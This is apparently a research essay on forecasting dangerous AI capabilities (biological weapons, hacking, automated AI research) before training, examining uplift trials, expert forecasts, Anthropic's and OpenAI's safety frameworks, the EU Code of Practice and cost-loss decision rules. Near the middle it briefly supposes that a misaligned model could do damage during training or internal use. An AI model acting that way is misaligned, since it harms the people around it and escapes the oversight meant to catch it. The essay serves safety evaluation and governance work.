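Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter protections as a precaution, was one of the models in the trial. The results don't settle whether it needed those protections, because the upper end of the estimate is still consistent with substantial help. They also came nine months after the release, when Anthropic already had newer models.

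Hacking tests leave a similar gap between score and harm. Moonshot's test used already disclosed flaws and gave the model a hint. OpenAI's "High" level concerns previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems. So the model's score of 90.5% shows that it can write attacks, but not that it can find flaws itself or avoid detection.

### What the experts expected

Specialists can judge evidence that no formula includes, so a developer might ask them to predict the danger directly, but their record is mixed. In a companion study done before the results of the laboratory trial were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) estimated how many participants would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had also made their own assumptions when deciding how many people to recruit.

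| Group | Researchers' assumption | Experts and superforecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 18.8% | 12.0% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 40.4% | 27.0% | 5.2% |

The experts' forecast implied about 21 successes in the group with models, but there were four. It implied about nine in the internet group, where there were five, a difference that could easily be chance. It is therefore much clearer that the experts overestimated how well beginners would do with models than that they overestimated beginners in general. They expected models to raise the success rate by a factor of 2.25, which is within the trial's wide interval.

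People who hadn't used the models made a similar mistake. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the internet group became more convinced that language models would have helped them, while participants who had the models became less convinced that the models were helping.

Experts have instead underestimated models on written tests. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts expected a certain result on a virology test to come after 2030, but a model had already reached it. The organisers could have prevented this mistake by testing current models and giving the experts the scores. Anderljung and colleagues noted the same tendency in 2023, after language models had exceeded forecasters' predictions on the MMLU exam questions.

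Experts who underestimate a model's test scores and overestimate how much a model with a given score would help a beginner may still estimate the danger reasonably well, because the two errors cancel out. A developer can't rely on this, because if it corrects only the first error by giving the experts up-to-date test results, their estimates of danger may become too high. It should ask them to forecast the score and the real-world effect separately, and check each forecast against results.

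In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini models for dangerous capabilities and asked professional forecasters when AI systems would pass the tests. Like trends by date, these forecasts help with long-term planning but don't give the probability that a particular training run will produce a system that passes.

### How Anthropic decides about a finished model

Even once a model exists and a developer can test it, the decision depends heavily on judgement. By September 2026 Anthropic was using two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon.

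The thresholds can also change. In August 2026, Anthropic listed an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. Anyone who had forecast when a model would cross the old threshold had to check whether the forecast still applied.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It reached the same decision about Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly across the biology tests, and it hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Comparison is sensible when two models are close in ability, but it helps little in judging a model much stronger than any before it.

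Most of the evidence on CB-2 comes from exercises with people rather than automated tests. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, found that the Mythos 5.1 decision rested mainly on exercises in which the model failed to give the people working with it good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. A scaling law needs results from a whole series of small models. Automated tests can provide these, but exercises with teams of experts cost too much to repeat for each model, and most small models would fail them completely.

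*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of one such exercise for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The participants worked on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the task in the allotted 16 hours without the model.

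By those measures, the model's usefulness had nearly doubled in seven weeks. But no report, with this model or an earlier one, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model supported literature searches and computer analysis very well but misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The company decided that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2.

A forecaster who extended the trend in working days would expect the model to reach the threshold soon, but one who used the feasibility scores would see no sign of this. The exercise doesn't establish which measure better indicates whether the model can replace a rare expert. Graders also estimated the time saved, and the participants' statements are their own impressions.

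Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably didn't cross CB-2, because the improvement over earlier models was modest. But Mowshowitz expects somebody to find a way around the remaining weaknesses with some future model, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". The results give this worry some support. If poor judgement is these models' main weakness, they resemble the hacker that succeeds at nine steps and nearly always fails at the tenth. Better searches and faster analysis would raise most of the scores without bringing the model much closer to a weapon. A moderate improvement in judgement could then make a large difference.

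Mowshowitz also asks Anthropic to explain what result would have triggered the threshold. If the rule were, for example, that two independent reports must score 6 or more out of 10 for feasibility, a forecaster could at least make a prediction that the exercise would later confirm or refute. Anthropic might still choose the wrong rule, but it would have to defend its choice before knowing which models would pass.

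Anthropic does use a number for AI research, where the concern is that models will greatly speed up the development of their successors. In September it reported that its internal measures didn't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. For this risk, it can try to measure the real-world effect directly instead of inferring it from a test.

Outsiders have less evidence. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Opus 5.5 and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It looked for signs of dramatic acceleration and did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

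METR's November estimate of the speedup in progress at Anthropic ranged from below 2x to above 2x. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but Mowshowitz cited METR's estimate and thought it had.

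## What forecasts do developers and regulators ask for?

Most of the rules that developers follow require them to test existing models. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also estimate when they will next have a model more dangerous than any they have now.

### The European duty

The EU's AI Act obliges companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale hacking and weapons of mass destruction. A company can show that it complies by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted, or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the obligations began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them starting a year later.

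A company that signs the Code writes a safety framework. For a risk such as hacking, the framework sorts models into tiers, at least one of which is higher than anything the company has built. Measure 1.1 of the Code requires the company to describe the protections it would need at each tier and to estimate when it "reasonably" foresees having a model beyond the highest tier it has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts or surveys made jointly with other companies. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

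The estimate concerns when the company will *have* such a model, so it covers models still in development. This is useful because some protections have to be in place before release.

To choose a safety argument, a developer needs the probability that a particular model will reach the next capability tier, but this forecast estimates a date. A probability distribution over dates can give the developer that probability. Suppose a company plans to finish one model each quarter and gives a 30% chance of having a model in the next tier by the end of March and a 60% chance by the end of June. The first model then has a 30% chance of reaching the tier. If it doesn't, the second has a 30 in 70, or 43%, chance. A company can also comply by reporting only "six to eighteen months", but that range doesn't contain enough information for this calculation.

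The word "reasonably" is also open to interpretation. A company that sees a 10% chance of reaching the next tier by March and a 50% chance by September could defend either month as the date it reasonably foresees. If its safeguards take eight months to build, it should plan around March.

Measure 1.1 does not require the company to say how long the protections will take to build. With that figure, an official could work out whether the protections will be ready by the time they are needed.

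Companies reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think one has become inadequate, for example because they are about to change how they develop models. A year is a long time between reassessments if progress is speeding up as much as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests.

Regulators also depend on the company's own definitions. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But providers still partly define compliance, and they decide which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The same problem affects forecasts, because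 a company that sets its next tier very high can honestly predict that it won't reach that tier for years.

### What OpenAI has published

Signatories must give the AI Office their complete framework within five business days of confirming it, but the public may see much less. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets the European rules and a similar law in California. The document serves as the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. It defines three tiers each for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. It does not estimate when OpenAI will reach a higher tier.

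OpenAI may have given its estimates to the AI Office privately, but it could also have included them in the public document. A sample framework that METR (2025) wrote for companies to copy has a section for such estimates, headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

An estimate for hacking would have been especially interesting. The third hacking tier in OpenAI's document has nearly the same definition as OpenAI's Critical level, and OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical about three months after publishing the document. Because OpenAI didn't publish an estimate, outsiders can't compare any date it had in mind in May with what happened.

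Astra also reached the top of OpenAI's scale for hacking. A company has to forecast when it will pass the highest tier it has reached, but in May OpenAI had no hacking tier above the third. To make another forecast, it would first have to define a fourth tier, which means describing a degree of danger that no model has yet shown.

OpenAI describes two cautious practices instead of a public forecast. It treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what people will get a model to do, and it treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. These rules are sensible for a finished model, but they don't help anyone decide in advance which safety argument to start preparing, because both depend on a test result.

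The same is true of the occasions when OpenAI says it may run its lighter tests, which are when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. The Code suggests other possible triggers, including the amount of training compute and the stage of development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so OpenAI needs some kind of earlier estimate to ensure that they are ready on time.

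### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, relied more openly on prediction. Anthropic described its system of safety levels as partly "building the airplane while flying it", because the higher levels were for systems that nobody had built. Passing the policy's tests was supposed to show that a model would still be below the dangerous level after a further sixfold increase in scale.

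This requirement amounts to a difficult forecast. In the invented family of models used earlier to explain observational scaling laws, a model that scores 12% on a hacking test would score 39% with six times the compute. If the estimate of the larger model's general ability is off by 0.25 in either direction, the predicted score could range from 19% to 64%. A company with a danger line at 50% couldn't tell whether it had its buffer.

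Anthropic found that it couldn't make such predictions with confidence. In October 2024, after a year under the policy, it reviewed its compliance. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy updates that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that the company had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed little risk at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

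The second version of the policy dropped the sixfold figure. It kept a trigger based on compute, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out in detail. A model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one, and either of two conditions was enough:

- Its effective compute had risen fourfold, judged by automated tests in areas relevant to the risk.
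- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

Effective compute rises with better methods as well as with more operations. If a new training recipe makes a model as good at the relevant tasks as the old recipe would have with four times the computation, effective compute has risen fourfold, even with the same number of operations. The second condition is based on elapsed time because Anthropic had no way to measure gains from post-training. It had previously allowed only three months, but found that its teams were rushing to repeat the tests when they could have been improving them.

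The fourfold trigger determines when to test a model but doesn't predict what the test will find. At the end of the assessment, Anthropic had to forecast how much elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would do on the same tasks by the next round of testing. Anthropic called these forecasts informal in its policy and hoped to improve them until "they can be relied upon for risk judgments", so it evidently didn't think they were reliable enough for that in May 2025.

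### What Anthropic had to do before training

Version 2.2 did not require a forecast before a training run began. But it committed Anthropic to describing the safeguards for each capability threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. To be sure of doing this before training, the company would have to forecast which models would reach the threshold.

The policy also provided for measurements during training. If an existing model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would compare any new model in pretraining with it. Once the new model's effective compute equalled the existing model's, Anthropic would pause training until the security was ready. It promised to warn its staff that such pauses could happen. If a finished model was only just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit the next increase to less than fourfold.

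Developers need much less foresight under these rules than they did under the buffer. A developer that watches a model during pretraining only has to notice when it has caught up with a known model. But this works only if the relevant ability shows up during pretraining, and Anthropic's models have since shown that a lot can be gained afterwards. The three Claude Sonnet models with identical losses differed by more than ten points on Anthropic's capability index.

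### Roadmaps in place of triggers

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the new version has no compute trigger. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, requires no capability forecast before training.

Anthropic mainly justifies the rewrite by arguing that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if it stopped to build protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. That argument has little to do with forecasting. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe another stated reason: the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean very expensive protections or a pause. A poor forecaster would have had the same incentive to be optimistic.

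A third reason does involve prediction. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then be necessary. It found listing controls for future capability levels too rigid, and now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue at each level.

Two kinds of document replaced the triggers. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public but non-binding goals for better protections. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the risks from its current models, including some that only its employees use. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish one. These deadlines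 all concern models that already exist.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They came to view it more positively because the roadmap and reports make the company more transparent, though they note that Anthropic still largely judges itself.

To choose between safety arguments, a developer needs to know when protections should be ready and when models will need them. The roadmap gives only the first kind of date, such as the one for the red-teaming goal that Anthropic met in October. The European duty covers only the second. A company that published both could show whether it expected its protections to be ready in time.

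Anthropic's rewritten policy no longer requires even the informal forecasts of 2025, though the company may still make forecasts internally. The only forward-looking content a Risk Report must include is an outline of how the company will continue to monitor and reduce the risks. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policy with British government guidance, had recommended that companies follow Anthropic's example and forecast future capabilities as well as test current ones.

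Expectations about the future remain in two places. One is the threshold for automated research, which a model can cross if Anthropic observes "or expects" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused by AI research tools. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year's progress equals a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at the doubled pace equals an 81-fold increase. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and admits that it has been hard to make precise.

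The other is a promise to delay development as needed if Anthropic has developed or will "imminently" develop a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. To keep this promise, Anthropic has to forecast the capabilities of its own next model and its competitors' models. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the promise applies.

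### A number of operations as a forecast

EU legislators have used a much simpler predictor, training compute alone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU presumes a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risks, so its developer must meet the safety and security obligations. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are all above this threshold.

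There is a good case for forecasting training compute. A developer can calculate it from the training plan, and so can start on its obligations months ahead. For example, a network with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × (10^11) × (2 × 10^13) operations, or 1.2 × 10^25. The calculation doesn't require a benchmark, which a model might have seen in training, or a panel of experts. Compute also predicts general ability reasonably well when training methods stay the same.

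The threshold is also meant only to identify models that somebody should examine, and the examination then assesses whether they are dangerous. If a harmless model meets the threshold, the developer does some unnecessary work. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because the law may then not require anyone to examine it.

Any such threshold is arbitrary for models close to it. With 15 trillion tokens instead of 20, the same network would use 9 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the threshold, although its loss would be less than 0.01 higher by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Legislators can accept this, as they do with speed limits. The larger problem is that the ability a developer gets from 10^25 FLOP keeps changing. In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, better data alone cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025. If the same factor held for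 large models, a developer with 2025 data could match a 10^25 FLOP model built on 2019 data with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the threshold.

A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world. The EU's lower threshold covers more of them, but how many more depends on figures that Anthropic hasn't published.

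Compute probably predicts some abilities better than others. Zhang and colleagues found that the best score models can reach on hard mathematics with a given amount of compute rises over time. If the same is true of hacking, a fixed compute threshold will get worse at predicting hacking ability every year.

Lowering the threshold would restore some of its reach, but it would also cover many ordinary models. The current threshold is already covering more of them, without any change in the law, because training runs keep growing. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that 10^25 FLOP may soon fail to single out the most advanced models. The same threshold can therefore come to include too many less advanced models while becoming less predictive of what the most advanced ones can do.

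Effective compute, as Anthropic used it, corrects for better methods. But a company has to measure it on its own models with tests it chooses, so a regulator that relied on it would lose the main advantage of raw compute, which is that outsiders can check it fairly easily. OpenAI uses the legal compute thresholds to decide which models its regulatory framework covers, but not in its Preparedness Framework.

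### The record of forecasts

Developers have put a few predictions on record that others could check. OpenAI registered forecasts of GPT-4's scores at writing short Python functions, which isn't a dangerous ability. Its 2025 warnings about dangerous abilities in biology and hacking were too vague to score.

None of these predictions gives the probability that a particular planned model will reach a given level of danger, so no one can use them to calculate how often a developer's forecasts of danger come true.

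The outcome of a single forecast is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good, even if the forecast was precise. A developer that gives a 10% chance of Critical and then gets a Critical model may have been careless or merely unlucky. Suppose it gives 10% for each of ten models. If that is right, there is only a 7% chance that three or more will reach Critical, so three would be fairly strong evidence that its forecasts are too low. But if the true chance is 30% for each model, there is still a 38% chance that fewer than three will reach Critical, and the developer's threefold underestimate could go unnoticed.

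One company might need years to accumulate ten comparable forecasts. The AI Office could collect them faster because it receives every signatory's framework, with version numbers and a log of changes. It could compare each company's estimated dates with when its models actually reached the next tier. The frameworks are confidential, but the AI Office could perhaps publish the average error without naming anyone. This would require companies to give probabilities or clearly defined ranges, and to keep their tiers unchanged until the forecast date.

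## How should an uncertain forecast decide which safety argument to prepare?

A developer that gives its next model a 25% chance of crossing a capability threshold still has to decide whether to build the safeguards. Farmers and road crews face the same kind of decision when frost is forecast, and weather researchers have a simple rule for it called the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the rule to the early twentieth century. Researchers still use it to judge new forecasting systems, and *GenCast* (2023) used it to evaluate a machine-learning weather model.

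### The rule

Preparing costs C whether or not the bad event happens. Being unprepared costs L if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the probability of the event is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so preparing is cheaper when

p > C / L

For an AI developer, the event to prepare for is the finished model crossing the threshold. Preparing means building safeguards and gathering evidence for a safeguards argument. If the model crosses the threshold and the developer hasn't prepared, the developer has only an inability argument, which no longer works.

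The cut-off can be very low. Richardson cites estimates that put C/L at 12.5% for gritting roads in winter and 2% to 5% for orchard owners. An orchard owner with a ratio of 3% should protect the trees when the chance of damaging weather is 4%, and will usually find afterwards that the trees didn't need protection. A developer that follows the rule should also expect to build some safeguards that its model turns out not to need.

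The rule assumes that preparation removes the whole loss, that the stated probabilities are reliable, that all consequences can be measured on one numerical scale, and that the user cares only about the average outcome. All four assumptions are doubtful for AI, and a numerical example makes it easier to see how much they matter.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer loses 10 units by preparing and 60 by being unprepared. The cut-off probability for preparing is then 10/60, or 16.7%. The developer treats a score of 70 on its hacking test as the capability threshold, and forecasts that its next model will score 62. Its forecast errors follow a normal distribution, so about two-thirds of them are smaller than one standard deviation.

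| Standard deviation | Chance of scoring 70 or more | Average cost of not preparing | Cost of preparing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 15.9% | 9.5 | 10 | don't prepare |
| 12 points | 25.2% | 15.1 | 10 | prepare |

Both rows have the same forecast score, and only the width of the forecast changes the decision. Preparing becomes the better choice once the standard deviation exceeds about 8.3 points. A developer that believes its standard deviation is 8 when it is really 12 will not prepare, and its average loss will be 15.1 instead of 10.

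*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives an equivalent rule based on a score instead of a probability. With a cut-off of 16.7%, the developer finds the score that its model has an 83.3% chance of staying below, and prepares if that score is above 70. The score is 69.7 for the narrower forecast and 73.6 for the wider one, so the developer prepares only under the wider forecast. The developer can safely rely on an inability argument only if the forecast is at least about one standard deviation below the threshold. If being unprepared led to a loss of 1,000 units, the cut-off would be 1% and the forecast would have to be at least 2.3 standard deviations below the threshold, which is 19 points for the narrower forecast and 28 for the wider one.

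A forecasting method's published average error is therefore a poor guide to this decision. A method that is off by 2 points on average could still be badly wrong about how often a model forecast at 62 scores above 70. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, found a similar problem when they compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learning one on simulated decisions about frost protection, heat protection and how much wind power to promise. Better forecasts did not reliably lead to better decisions, and the ranking of the two models could change even between similar tasks. Raeth and Ludwig explain that good calibration, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, is essential where the best action changes. In the hacking example, the best action changes around a score of 70, so confusing a 30 with a 40 would hardly matter.

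Raeth and Ludwig also measure the gap between the loss a forecast led its user to expect and the loss that followed. A developer could do this for its past models. Suppose it gave each of ten models a 15.9% chance of crossing the capability threshold and didn't prepare for any of them to cross. At 60 units per crossing, it expected to lose about 95 units in total. If three models crossed, it lost 180, which suggests that its forecasts were too low or too narrow. Raeth and Ludwig made up their cost functions, so their study shows that such a gap can occur, but not how large it would be for an AI company.

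### Loosening the assumptions

In the example, a score of 70 is a sharp line between safe and dangerous, but Anthropic's biology decisions required considerable judgement about where the line was. Suppose the true danger line is centred on 70 with a standard deviation of 6 points, independent of the forecast error. With the narrower forecast, the combined standard deviation is √(8² + 6²), or 10 points, and the chance of crossing the line rises from 15.9% to 21.2%. The developer should now prepare, even though its forecast of the score hasn't changed.

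Safeguards also rarely remove the whole loss. If they remove only a share s of it, the cut-off becomes C / (s × L). With safeguards that remove 60% of the loss, the cut-off rises from 16.7% to 27.8%, and by this rule the developer with the wider forecast should no longer prepare. But the rule compares only two options, and a developer with weak safeguards still needs to consider others, such as training a smaller model or postponing the run until it has better safeguards.

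The loss depends on whether tests of the finished model find the dangerous ability. The developer loses time if they do, but people outside the company may get hurt if they don't. Suppose a delay counts as a loss of 50 units, serious harm counts as 1,000, and the tests miss the ability 1% of the time. The average loss is then 59.5, close to the 60 in the example. If the tests miss it 5% of the time, the average loss is 97.5 and the cut-off falls to 10.3%. Better testing of finished models therefore reduces the average loss from a forecast error.

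If tests miss a dangerous capability, prepared safeguards reduce the harm only if the developer turns them on without waiting for proof that the model needs them, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

### What can wait until training has begun

If training takes five months and the safeguards work takes eight, as in the earlier example, the developer has to start that work based only on a forecast. But if, within that work, stronger security takes eight months, red-teaming three and adjusting the filters two, only the security work has to start before training. The developer can leave the other tasks until it has tested a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

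Some steps take so little work that even a small chance of needing them is reason enough to take them. One is sketching the safeguards argument, which takes little work compared with building the safeguards. Buhl and colleagues would have developers begin this sketch while planning the training run.

A checkpoint can change the decision a great deal. Suppose the developer started with the wider forecast, 62 with a standard deviation of 12. Halfway through training, it uses a checkpoint to forecast the final score again and gets 72, with a standard deviation of 8. If the errors of the two forecasts are independent, it should weight each forecast by one divided by its squared standard deviation, which gives the new forecast 69% of the weight. The combined forecast is 68.9 with a standard deviation of 6.7, and the chance of crossing the threshold rises from 25% to 44%. If the checkpoint forecast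 had been 58 instead, the combined forecast would be 59.2 and the chance of crossing only 5%.

A developer that started with the narrower forecast and did not prepare would be worse off. After the same checkpoint result of 72, it would put the chance of crossing at 30%, well above the cut-off, with only two and a half months of training left. If it began the security work then, it would finish five and a half months after training ended.

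The two forecasts may also share a mistake. If both assume the same amount of reinforcement learning and the company later triples it, both will be too low, and the combined standard deviation of 6.7 will be too small. A checkpoint from pretraining won't reveal the mistake.

When a task could start now or later, the developer has to decide whether to wait. Messori, Jewson and Scher (2021), in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?*, extended the cost-loss model to this case and found that the answer depends on how much the forecast is likely to change. In an invented example, a developer now estimates a 25% chance of crossing. It expects the checkpoint to bring a one in three chance of raising that estimate to 60% and a two in three chance of lowering it to 7.5%.

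- Preparing now costs 10.
- If rushed preparation after the checkpoint costs 15, waiting costs (1/3) × 15 + (2/3) × 7.5% × 60, which is 8. The developer should wait.
- If rushed preparation costs 25, waiting costs 11.3, and the developer should prepare now.
- If the work can't be finished in time at any price, waiting costs 15, exactly as much as ignoring the checkpoint.

Messori and colleagues tested their method on real temperature forecasts, where it led to better decisions than three simpler schemes in most settings. To use the method, a developer has to know how much its forecasts usually change between the start and the middle of a training run. It could find out by using checkpoints from earlier models to make the forecasts it would have made at the time.

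The last two lines of the list also suggest that a developer with poor forecasts should try to prepare faster. If it can cut eight months of security work to two, it can wait for a checkpoint instead of relying on a guess made before training.

OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that late preparation can be quick when a company already has protections to build on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the release the next day. By August, OpenAI had been deploying models with protections for the High level for six months, so it was extending an existing system. The short delay doesn't prove that the protections were good enough, since a company with a finished model has a strong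 incentive to hurry.

### Warning lines below the threshold

Developers can also avoid long-range forecasts by watching for early signs of a dangerous capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes tests that should show when a system is approaching a threshold. Pistillo (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, suggests breaking each dangerous capability into precursors, which are easier capabilities that a model would probably acquire first. Developers would report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as their internal tests found it, instead of waiting for release.

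The safety margin between the warning line and the threshold must be wide enough for the developer to notice the warning and finish preparing. Suppose the hacking score rises by 3 points a month, the developer tests every two months, and the safeguards take four months to prepare. A model could pass the warning line just after a test, so the developer needs a margin of six months, or 18 points, which puts the warning line at 52 for a threshold of 70.

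If progress then doubles to 6 points a month, a model that was just below 52 at one test reaches 70 three months later. The developer sees the warning at the next test, two months after the first, and finishes the safeguards six months after the first, which is three months too late. So even with a warning line, the developer still has to predict how fast scores will rise over the next six months, though not the score of a particular model. That is probably easier, although a single training run can produce most of a year's progress at once unless the developer also tests checkpoints.

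Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe two ways early-warning tests can fail. First, the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so that a model acquires both between two tests. More frequent testing would solve this. Second, the precursor and the dangerous ability may arrive together, for instance because a third factor causes both. Then there is no warning period, however often the developer tests.

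That third factor can be better software around an existing model. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common kind of software flaw. In the original test, it exploited 5% of the flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. A safety margin based on the original result would have disappeared without further training.

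Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers can't reliably forecast dangerous capabilities from precursors. They show that such forecasts can fail, but not how often. They acknowledge that a failed forecast is less serious for misuse, because a developer can still test the finished model thoroughly and hold it back. It is more serious if the model is misaligned, because the model could do damage during training or internal use.

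Even a well-placed warning line depends on how sensitive the tests are. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this by putting danger on a single scale and taking the highest level that the tests detect as the estimate. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they reveal a crossing is

1 − e^(−kd)

where d is how far the model is past the line and k is the sensitivity. With k = 2, the tests have a 63% chance of revealing a model half a unit past the line, and an 86% chance for a model one unit past it. On average, the estimate is 1/k, or half a unit, below the true level, so a developer should lower its warning line by at least that much. Test sensitivity may also fall at higher levels, where nobody has built many tests yet, so the lag can grow as models improve. Bova and colleagues recommend spending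 some of the testing budget on levels well above today's models and some on levels close to them.

### Preparing for the worst every time

A developer could skip forecasting and prepare the safety argument for the highest capability level each model might plausibly reach. Richardson's method can be used to compare that policy with forecasting. Suppose one model in five crosses the threshold and preparing costs 10. The imperfect forecasts in this table also raise a false alarm for 20% of the models that don't cross.

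| Policy | Average cost per model if being unprepared costs 60 | If it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 12 | 200 |
| Always prepare | 10 | 10 |
| Prepare on a forecast that catches 40% of crossings | 9.6 | 122.4 |
| Prepare on a forecast that catches 80% of crossings | 5.6 | 43.2 |
| Prepare on a perfect forecast | 2 | 2 |

When being unprepared costs 60, a good forecast saves almost half the cost of always preparing, while a poor one saves hardly anything. When it costs 1,000, relying on even the good forecast is much worse than always preparing, because a few missed crossings outweigh all the savings. The developer could do better by preparing at lower forecast probabilities, but with a cut-off of 1% it would prepare for nearly every model anyway. The case for always preparing therefore gets stronger as the harm gets more serious.

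The case for building the safeguards early is even stronger if the next few models will need them anyway, because the developer then pays only for building them sooner. If that costs 3 units instead of 10, the cut-off falls to 5%. OpenAI announced a policy of this kind for the High level of hacking ability in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) and treated a model as High two months later.

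Safeguards take work to build, and using them can also hinder legitimate customers. OpenAI writes in the same post that no system can completely prevent misuse in cybersecurity without severely hurting defensive work. A defender looking for flaws in a hospital's network asks many of the same questions as an attacker. OpenAI planned to reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders more access, which also takes time to set up.

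The policy is also hard to apply at the highest levels, because nobody knows what would count as adequate preparation. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Critical model as one that could create unprecedented routes to severe harm. A red team working through a list of known attacks would miss any that no one has thought of. When Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had yet stress-tested the alternatives to an inability argument in the real world.

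For such a level, spending on preparation may reduce the loss only a little, and the developer can't solve this simply by spending more. Buhl and colleagues say that developers should not deploy a sufficiently advanced system until they can make an adequate case for it. A forecast then helps the developer decide whether to train the model or how large to make it. Without a forecast, the developer may train a model that none of its prepared arguments fit.

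A sensible compromise is to prepare every model for the next level up, if the developer knows how to build the safeguards, and to reserve forecasting for the level above that. OpenAI's 2025 policy covered only the preparation, and the Astra pause shows why it also needed the forecasting.

### The temptation to forecast low

The developer makes the forecast and pays for the safeguards, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If the developer in the example counts only 20 of the 60 units of loss as its own, its cut-off rises from 16.7% to 50%. It can then make an honest forecast of 25% and still not prepare. Checking the forecast wouldn't catch this, so an outside reviewer would also have to check the costs and losses used to set the cut-off.

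The forecast is also easy to manipulate. A company that wants to avoid preparing could keep its predicted score at 62 and reduce the standard deviation from 12 to 8. Few people outside the forecasting team would notice, whereas lowering the predicted score might look suspicious.

Bova and colleagues say competition adds to the pressure and is one of the main reasons testing may fall behind. Barnett and Thiergart expect similar trouble after a test shows signs of danger, because companies will have strong economic reasons to look for a quick, incomplete fix or to argue that the science of testing is too young to justify stopping. Companies that make this argument are using uncertainty, which should widen a forecast, as an excuse to ignore the forecast.

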